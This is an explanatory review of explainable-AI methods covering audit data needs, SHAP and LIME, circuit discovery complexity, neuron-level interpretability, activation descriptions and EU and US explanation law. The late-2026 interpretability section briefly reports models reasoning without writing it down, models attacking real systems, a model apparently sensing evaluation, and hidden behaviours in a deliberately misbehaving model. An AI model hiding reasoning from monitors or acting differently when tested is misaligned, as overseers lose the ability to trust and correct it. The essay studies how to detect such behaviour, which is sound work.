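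The theorems therefore don't settle how many inputs the best audit needs with 20 features. With 100 features and regions that again span half of each range, the lower bound alone is about 2 × 10²⁶ inputs. Audits need far fewer inputs when the regions are large. If each rule restricts only three features to half their range, the looser audit takes roughly 150,000. Correlation between features can also reduce the number, since if all 20 features were copies of one another, half of all inputs would fall in the region.

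The amount of data the audit needs depends on the smallest region, so a single applicant with a tiny region can make the bound useless. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the average squared error in estimating the share of positive labels in each input's region. For an anchor, this share gives the precision. The amount of data needed then depends mainly on how many inputs can lie outside one another's regions while each region still contains both labels, and also on how flexible the possible models are. The paper's upper and lower bounds on this amount match up to logarithmic factors. But cutting each of the 20 features in half gives 1,048,576 separate boxes, and if each contains both labels, the audit still needs a very large sample.

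### How small are the regions in practice?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which a linear explanation must have either a large error or a tiny region. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear classifier on a ball is used to explain a point on the outer sphere, either the classifier disagrees with the model on at least 1/6 of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a 3^(1−d) fraction of all the data. In 20 dimensions, that fraction is about one in 1.2 billion.

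They chose the gaps between the spheres to suit the number of dimensions, so the example doesn't show how common such data are. They expect explanations of images to have equally tiny regions, because a linear classifier that fits near one photograph would work on almost no other natural photograph. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features.

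Checking explanations against test data can reveal faults. The 2025 paper *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* used explanations of positive predictions to predict the model's output on that data. LIME's false positive rates were 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on three credit datasets, while the rule-based explanations had no false positives.

SHAP falls outside the definition because a list of scores specifies neither a region nor a classifier. The auditor can test additive completeness by checking that each applicant's output minus the sum of their scores equals the average output, but any set of scores with the right sum passes. Günther and colleagues suggest stating a region and a tolerance alongside the scores, so that the explanation claims everyone in the region has nearly the same scores. The auditor could then disprove the claim, but only if they saw someone in the region with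 a very different score.

### What a passed audit leaves open

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think an explainer must pass an audit to be trusted, but that passing is not sufficient. An explanation whose region contains only x has a local loss of zero but reveals nothing beyond the prediction. Two different explanations can also pass equally well. If the people with low incomes in a region are exactly those who rent, a classifier based on income and one based on renting have the same local loss there, even if the model uses only one of the two features.

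Auditors also have to choose what to test. In the United States, creditors who refuse a loan must state the principal reasons. Suppose a model gives a 0.9 probability of refusal to anyone with both low income and high debt. It gives 0.5 to other people with missed payments, and 0.1 to everyone else. An applicant with all three problems gets 0.9, and two possible reasons compare as follows:

| Stated reason | Probability with only this problem | Probability without this problem |
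|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Low income | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A test called sufficiency keeps only the stated reason and ranks explanations by how close the output stays to 0.9, which puts missed payments first. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the stated reason and ranks explanations by how far the output falls, which puts low income first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third, which checks how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the output, can each rank explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that auditors must justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, comprehensiveness seems better, since clearing up the missed payments alone would change nothing.

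What auditors check also affects what providers have reason to report. If auditors check only the factors an explanation mentions, a provider can keep a factor from being checked by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends reserving a small part of a limited budget for checks that do not depend on the explanation. In theory, this removes the incentive to leave factors out, and experiments with five language models were consistent with that.

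### What uncertainty estimates add

Some explainers report how uncertain their own scores are. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. They model the output at each perturbed input z as

f(z) = φᵀz + error,

where φ is the vector of scores and the error has a larger variance for inputs farther from x. For N samples with average weight π̄ and a weighted mean squared error of s², the variance of a score is approximately

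4s²/(π̄N).

A poor fit therefore widens the interval for a given number of samples, but more samples still shrink it toward zero. For the coin function x₁·x₂, with all four inputs weighted equally, the interval for each score is about ±0.1 with 100 samples and ±0.01 with 10,000. The best linear fit is still wrong by 0.25 at every input.

Slack and colleagues estimate this misfit as a separate error term and prove that the term's uncertainty converges to the surrogate's own error rather than to zero. Someone who sees only the intervals could still mistake a precise score for a faithful explanation.

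In experiments with 100 samples, the 95% intervals contained the "true" scores 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP. These scores came from the best-fitting linear model, which the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples, so the results show only that the intervals were a good guide to sampling error. An outsider also has to trust the provider to compute the intervals honestly.

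### Giving auditors more access

An audit needs much less data if the auditor can choose inputs instead of waiting for random ones to land in the right region. In the 20-feature example, an auditor who can choose inputs needs about 738 queries inside a region to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Getting 738 inputs in that region by chance would take about 774 million applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system with chosen inputs.

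Choosing inputs is easy here because we know how the features are distributed. With real people, the auditor also needs to know which combinations of features occur and how often. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the model refuses people with incomes below £30,000, but it actually approves those without debts. The anchor's precision is 0.95 if 5% of low-income applicants have no debts, and 0.6 if 40% do. An auditor who knew every detail of the model might still not know which figure is correct. Bressan and colleagues prove that for some models and regions, no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate for every possible data distribution, even if the auditor knows the model completely.

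Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see a third-party auditor with more access to the model, and perhaps to its training data, as the only way forward, but leave the exact kind of access to future work. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

- Black-box access lets auditors choose inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the activations of certain neurons.
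- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and gradients, and lets auditors retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

Black-box access and representative data may be enough to check a local explanation. An auditor with white-box access but no such data would not know how common each kind of applicant is.

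Companies often object that such access would expose valuable models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors either run any test through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights or work at secure sites under legal agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced AI models is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion.

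Cryptography can settle part of the question without revealing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) consider pooled checks infeasible for individual customers, so in *ExpProof* the bank proves that it computed each explanation correctly. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so neither can choose the samples alone.

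For a small neural network with two layers of 16 units, standard LIME proofs took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Proofs for much larger models would presumably take longer. The proof doesn't cover how the bank trained the model. Yadav and colleagues note that explanations must also be faithful and stable to deserve trust. A customer could verify every step of the calculation and still receive a linear surrogate that fits the model badly.

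## Which limits remain when the model's internals are open?

Some limits of explainers exist only because people cannot see the model. Others remain even for someone who can read every weight, run the model on any input and change any step of its computation. This person may still not know why the model refused a loan. Günther and colleagues' framework does not capture this gap, because it counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out some functions in the class F, and with full access F contains only the model itself.

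| Limit | Does full access remove it? |
|---|---|
| A local explanation leaves the outputs at other inputs open | Yes, for any input someone tries, but trying all of them may take too long |
| Queries cannot distinguish two models that work differently inside | Yes, because the weights differ |
| Outside audits need huge numbers of random inputs | Partly: auditors can choose inputs, but still need data on how common each kind of person is |
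| Feature rankings change when the model is retrained | Only for questions about the deployed model, not for questions about the world |
| Advice in the form of a single direction cannot always both work and vary smoothly | No |
| A complete explanation of a complex function must be long | No |
| Exact explanations can take too long to compute | No |

The bound on length is a theorem about functions, so faster computers cannot remove it. Computation time is a less certain limit, because hardness results describe the worst case and a particular model may be an easy case. For example, compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard even though anyone can read its probabilities. Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm still finished most of its test problems.

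### Explaining a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network. It is a form of post-hoc explanation because it takes the trained model as given, but it describes how the network computes an output rather than how the output depends on the input. Its basic unit is often the neuron, which computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that performs some task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can set all other neurons to zero and check whether the output stays the same.

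This test can have several correct answers. Suppose a network has two yes/no inputs and four hidden neurons, and answers "yes" if the total in the last column is above 0.5:

| Input | h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) | h₃ = x₁ + x₂ | h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
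| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs "yes" when exactly one input is 1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ can produce this behaviour alone, by detecting each of the two ways it can happen. So can h₃ and h₄, by counting the 1s and cancelling the count when both inputs are 1. Each pair reproduces the network's output on every input, and neither pair contains a smaller circuit that does. Someone who finds h₁ and h₂ first might call them the mechanism and switch them off to stop the behaviour, but the network's output would not change.

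One circuit can also have more than one interpretation. We can read h₃ as "at least one input is 1" and h₄ as "both are 1". We can then describe the output as either "h₃ is on and h₄ is off" or "exactly one of h₃ and h₄ is on". These rules differ only when h₄ is on and h₃ is off, a state that no input can produce. With full access we can force that state, and the network outputs "no", which matches the first rule. But it is debatable whether an unreachable state should decide what the circuit computes.

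### Starting from an algorithm

Researchers can also start from a proposed algorithm and look for its steps in the network. They run the network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A perfect score does not single out one algorithm. For example, a network might have three hidden neurons that copy its three inputs, and an output that is their sum. One algorithm adds the first two inputs and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. When the network runs on (1, 0, 1), replacing the first two neurons' values with those from (1, 1, 0) gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as the first algorithm predicts. Replacing the last two instead gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, as the second predicts. Both algorithms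 score 1 on all inputs, although the network adds all three values in one step.

The location of a step can be ambiguous too. We could change only the sum of the first two neurons and keep their difference, instead of replacing both. This gives activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, and the output is again 3, so a single direction in the space of activations fits the first algorithm as well as the whole plane does. Researchers have found the same ambiguities in small networks by listing and testing all the candidate explanations.

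Either algorithm is enough to predict the sum, but someone who wants to know how the network works needs stricter criteria, such as agreement between several kinds of test or a report of all the explanations that fit. Researchers still have to choose these criteria when they have full access to the model, although that access lets them run more experiments.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

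Circuit discovery searches for a subset of a network's neurons that accounts for a given behavior. A network with four hidden neurons has 16 possible subsets of them, but one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that under standard assumptions in computer science, several versions of this search have no efficient method that always works. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer feeds the next. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons.

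| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited number of neurons that produce a target output when given activations from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
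| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | – |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder, because checking an answer can also be infeasible. Checking a circuit with 30 yes/no inputs by running it on every combination of input values takes over a billion runs.

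The search is difficult partly because a set of neurons can fail even when one of its subsets works. In the four-neuron network, {h₁, h₂, h₃} gives the wrong answer at (1, 1), but {h₁, h₂} is correct on every input. A search that rejects a set must therefore still check its subsets.

Making the network shallow does not help in general, since the searches for circuits of limited size stay hard as the network grows wider. Approximation doesn't offer an easy way out either. For the hard problems of finding the smallest circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that

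- always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit,
- come as close to the smallest size, in percentage terms, as the user likes, or
- give the right answer with high probability, or in all but a few cases.

Proving that no efficient method can find circuits arbitrarily close to the smallest size does not by itself rule out an efficient method for finding one at most twice that size. The proofs also cover only circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much easier the search becomes if an approximate match is enough, which may be all a practitioner needs.

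Computers can quickly find a useful kind of circuit, called quasi-minimal. Such a circuit reproduces the model's output at a given input and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. To find one, we can remove neurons in any order until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, and a model with 1,000 neurons requires at most 1,000 runs.

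If we remove h₃, h₄ and h₁ in that order from the four-neuron network at input (1, 0), the answer changes only when we remove h₁. This gives the circuit of h₁ and h₂, with h₁ as the breaking point. The circuit is larger than necessary because h₂ is zero at this input. A circuit can also work at most inputs without being correct in general. For example, h₃ alone gives the right answer at three of the four inputs.

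Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed results of real circuit-finding programs. One popular program removes a component whenever doing so has little effect, which suits it to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The circuits it finds can look faithful on the test data but fail on other data.

These are all worst-case results. Trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues judged in 2025 that the evidence was against this. For given inputs, researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

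### What researchers could explain in late 2026

The practical difficulty has changed what large research teams try to do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and seven colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

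Lindsey cites urgency as well as difficulty. Developers have monitored language models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more of it without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Investigators also need to know why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems. The change of priorities is therefore evidence that full explanation is too slow for present needs, not that it is impossible.

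In the same months, other researchers became more optimistic about individual neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many had thought neurons were unreadable because they mix unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

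The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on these choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts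 on different occasions.

A network can be hard to understand even when each of its neurons is readable. In the four-neuron example, every neuron has a simple formula, but it still takes work to see that the network computes its answer twice. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. An explanation of how a model recalls one fact may therefore be long even if it is readable.

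The number of relevant neurons also grows with the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold.

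Partial explanations can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

### When is a text description of internal activity faithful?

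Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

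The accuracy figure is less impressive for rare concepts. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictor is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, only about 2% of the passages it flags will be correct. The simulation is a stronger test because the description must account for the neuron's effect. However, testing one neuron at a time does not show whether thousands of slightly wrong simulations would work together.

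Other methods describe the combined activity of many neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a list of activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. Both models received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

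The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. Suppose the activations record whether a document is in French or English. The first model could write "the user is a doctor" for French and "the user is a lawyer" for English, and the second could learn this code and reconstruct the activations perfectly. Both models start as copies of the model they describe, which may make such a code less likely, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

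A description of a model's activations can also be a good guess by the model that writes it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found results consistent with describing models relying on their own knowledge instead of the activations. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written this. But a describing model that could work out the prompt might produce the same description because the prompt looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

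A convincing test would need a comparison with a model that sees only the prompt, to show what the activations add, and an intervention. In the language example, researchers could change the description from "French" to "English", rebuild the activations, insert them into the original model and see whether it starts to treat the document as English. A private code about doctors and lawyers would fail this intervention test.

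Researchers can also test explanations on a model whose flaw they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their descriptions to AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents using other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the descriptions help, but an investigation can succeed even if some of the descriptions are false.

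Lindsey thinks monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly have become more urgent, because the model's written reasoning may reveal less than before. Checking every text description of that activity with an intervention would take a lot of compute, so anyone who relies on these descriptions to monitor a model needs to know how often they are wrong on cases with known answers, and how closely those cases resemble the ones the monitor will be used on.

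## When is it reasonable to rely on an explainer?

Whether it is reasonable to rely on an explanation depends on what people want to conclude from it and how easily they can check that conclusion. A developer who follows a misleading explanation may lose an afternoon, but a loan applicant who follows one may save for two years and then be refused again.

| Use | Typical conclusion | What must be true | Check |
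|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | "This feature may be causing errors" | Enough of the hints lead somewhere | Change the feature and run the model again |
| Finding irrelevant features | "The model uses nothing it shouldn't" | The explained inputs contain the irrelevant feature, and the user recognises it | Add the feature to other inputs; test on data from elsewhere |
| Recourse | "If I change this, the bank will approve me" | The advice fits the person's future features, and the bank keeps its model | A commitment from the bank that covers a stated range |
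| Contesting | "The decision about me is wrong" | The explanation reveals an error in this decision | Correct the data, query the model, add evidence |
| Certifying | "The system is safe for everyone" | The explanation holds for all relevant inputs | Representative tests, proofs, or a model that people can read |

### Debugging and exploration

A developer looking for faults can treat an explanation as a hint to test. After LIME indicated that a newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting", anyone with the model could delete those words and check whether its predictions changed, which would have exposed a false lead. If one hint in five leads to a real fault and each takes ten minutes to test, finding a fault takes 50 minutes on average. This is the strongest argument that explainers are useful heuristics, although a lack of hints doesn't show that a model has no faults.

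*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2025) proposes treating explanations like other statistics. A country's average income is useful, but it doesn't show how many people are poor. A SHAP score likewise summarises a complicated function in one number. Users therefore need to state their question first and then check whether the score answers it.

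### Dropping features with low scores

Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over many inputs and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove a feature the model depends on, even if the feature's score is zero for every real input.

A small example shows how. Suppose a model estimates the probability that someone will repay a loan from their job and where they live. Only three kinds of people exist, in equal numbers, but the model also gives an output for the other combinations:

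| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 (nobody) |
| Countryside | 0 (nobody) | 1 (nobody) | 0.5 |

For someone with job A in the city, revealing the job first lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.4, because the average includes the output of 0 for people with job A in the countryside. Revealing the job last raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. The two changes cancel, so the job gets a score of zero, and the same happens for the other two groups. But the model could not distinguish the two groups in the city without the job.

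The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data include the combinations that nobody has, and the average size of the job's score rises from 0 to about 0.07. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's average score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

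d²ε,

where d is the number of features. A similar guarantee, with an extra error term, covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP scores.

This guarantee is useful only when the scores are very small. With 10 features, an average score of 0.0001 guarantees an error below 0.01, but a score of 0.0025 guarantees only an error below 0.25, which is about what you'd get by always answering 0.5. The error is also an average over the shuffled data, so it can be larger for real people whose combinations of features are rare there. This isn't a problem if the score is exactly zero throughout the shuffled distribution, because the model then ignores the feature there.

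Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for choosing features, and they offer theirs to people who already use SHAP to do it. Retraining the model without a feature and comparing its accuracy on fresh data tests more directly whether that feature is needed for prediction.

### Finding reliance on irrelevant features

Early evidence suggested that explanations could expose models that relied on the wrong features. In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

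Those students saw explanations that highlighted the snow in the photos. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people who did not know what to look for. The researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, after adding an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class that had the signal in training.

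They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible irrelevant signals. They compared predictions alone with three kinds of explanation:

- heat maps of important pixels,
- lists of the most influential training images,
- scores for concepts that people had chosen in advance.

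Only the concept scores were effective in helping participants detect the problem, and only when participants had received the warning and the signal was visible.

An explanation of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag. The developer has to explain an image that contains the tag, and will know to do this only if they already suspect it. Heat maps could also highlight a signal that the model did not rely on.

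*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explainers may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and proposes a way to compare types of explainer on this task. This need not conflict with the user study, because a statistical test could detect differences between explanations that people overlook. But a hospital would then need the statistical test as well as the explainer.

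A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal can test this directly by adding the signal to other images and counting how many predictions change. To check for unknown signals, the developer can test the model on images from other hospitals. If accuracy falls, something is wrong, and explanations of the new errors might help to find the cause.

### Advising people on recourse

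An applicant who receives a counterfactual usually concludes that following it will lead to approval, but this is certain only if the applicant's new details match the counterfactual exactly and the model has not changed.

The model can change because people follow the advice. Suppose 95% of customers with at least $14,000 in their accounts repay their loans, compared with 80% of the rest, and the bank approves groups with a repayment rate above 90%. Some customers from the second group then borrow from relatives to reach $14,000, which doubles the size of the first group. If they are no more likely to repay than before, the first group's repayment rate falls to 87.5%. A retrained model that used only the balance would refuse everyone in that group, including the people who followed the advice.

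*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as starting from the assumption that the refusal was correct. Following good advice should therefore change both the decision and the applicant's ability to repay. An explainer with access only to the model cannot distinguish such advice from advice that changes only the decision.

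An explanation card could state whether the advice will still hold for the features the applicant is likely to have when they reapply. The bank can also promise to honour the advice until a stated date, even if it retrains the model. The applicant then does not have to work out what the explanation implies about the model.

### Contesting a decision

In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a bank refuses an applicant because of insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio, and tells her so. If she believes the bank has misjudged her, she needs evidence of a mistake, but this explanation gives her no way to show that the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some scholars think the right to an explanation derives from the right to contest, which makes this shortcoming more serious.

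Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations usually reveal too little even when people combine them with correct common sense. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, and a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved her with £30,100. If the two cases deserve the same decision, either the refusal or the approval is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which.

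LIME gives weaker evidence. Suppose a higher income should never reduce the probability of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative weight. If the surrogate fits well enough, some of the model's probabilities near the applicant must be wrong. But the error may be too small to change any decision, and it may not affect the applicant's own probability.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence:

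- Incorrect data: the bank has the wrong information about the applicant, and the model would approve her with the right information.
- Overlooked evidence: something the model does not consider would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating could show early drafts of the essay.
- Conflicting models: other models that the bank had equal reason to choose would have approved her.

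An applicant's most persuasive objection is probably that the data was incorrect, since a bank that trusts its model can hardly reject the model's answer for the correct data. To make this objection, the applicant needs to see the data and try changing it. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal right to do this without access to the model's internals.

If 35 out of 100 equally good models approve an applicant and 65 refuse her, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, whichever decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller share as a lower bound on the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong. The 65 models that refuse her could still be right, but the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model, so she could reasonably ask for a human review.

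All this assumes that the bank wants to make correct decisions. In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider disputes in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. The provider can choose the explainer and its settings, and the recipient usually has no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with. But a question such as "Would the model have approved me with this income?" has only one correct answer, so a court or regulator with access to the model can check the provider's answer.

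### What the law asks for

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score indicating very good credit.

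The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A counterfactual or a few direct queries could supply such an account. Feature scores are less suitable because they don't show what would have happened with other data. The word "actually" also rules out an explanation that describes only a poorly fitting surrogate. The theorems on explanation length are no obstacle, because the Court asks for a concise explanation, not a complete one.

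The judgment also helps with checking. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to query the model and to learn about conflicting models, but the Court did not establish either right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It entitles the people affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them this right. An explainer may help identify the main elements, but it analyzes only the model, so it can't show how much weight a loan officer gave to the model's output.

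Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). In July 2026 the European Union postponed the classification rules and the main obligations for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The right is therefore formally in force, but how much effect it has before the rules that define high-risk systems apply is debatable. The amended Act also exempts many systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

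In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to state their principal reasons for refusing a loan. A creditor can give the reasons straight away or tell applicants that they can ask for them, but saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

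The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A creditor can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can give different main reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
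| Debts | 15 | 25 | 28 |

Income is the main reason for the rejection when the applicant is compared with all applicants, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10 for debts. Debts become the main reason when the comparison is with applicants who just passed, with a shortfall of 13 points against 10 for income. If the model adds up the points, SHAP gives exactly these shortfalls as negative scores when it uses the same comparison group.

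An explainer's scores for more complicated models can be misleading, so before sending the notice, the creditor should change each listed factor and check whether the model's output improves. Even with an accurate notice, the applicant may not know how much to change or whether the change would be enough.

### Certifying a high-stakes system

A hospital that certifies a diagnostic system makes a claim about all its future patients. Plausible explanations cannot support that claim, because the system may behave differently for patients whose cases nobody has examined. The hospital needs accuracy tests on representative patients, including separate results for small groups. If it must rule out a particular failure, it needs a proof that covers every relevant input.

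In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. An explanation that agrees with a black-box model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. One such rule list predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, using only age, sex and previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

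Rudin also argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. This is plausible for tabular data with meaningful features, and a hospital can test it by comparing a simple model with a complex one on new patients. The argument is weaker for raw images and long texts, where the most accurate models are large neural networks.

A readable model doesn't ensure good decisions either. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following it when it was useful, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

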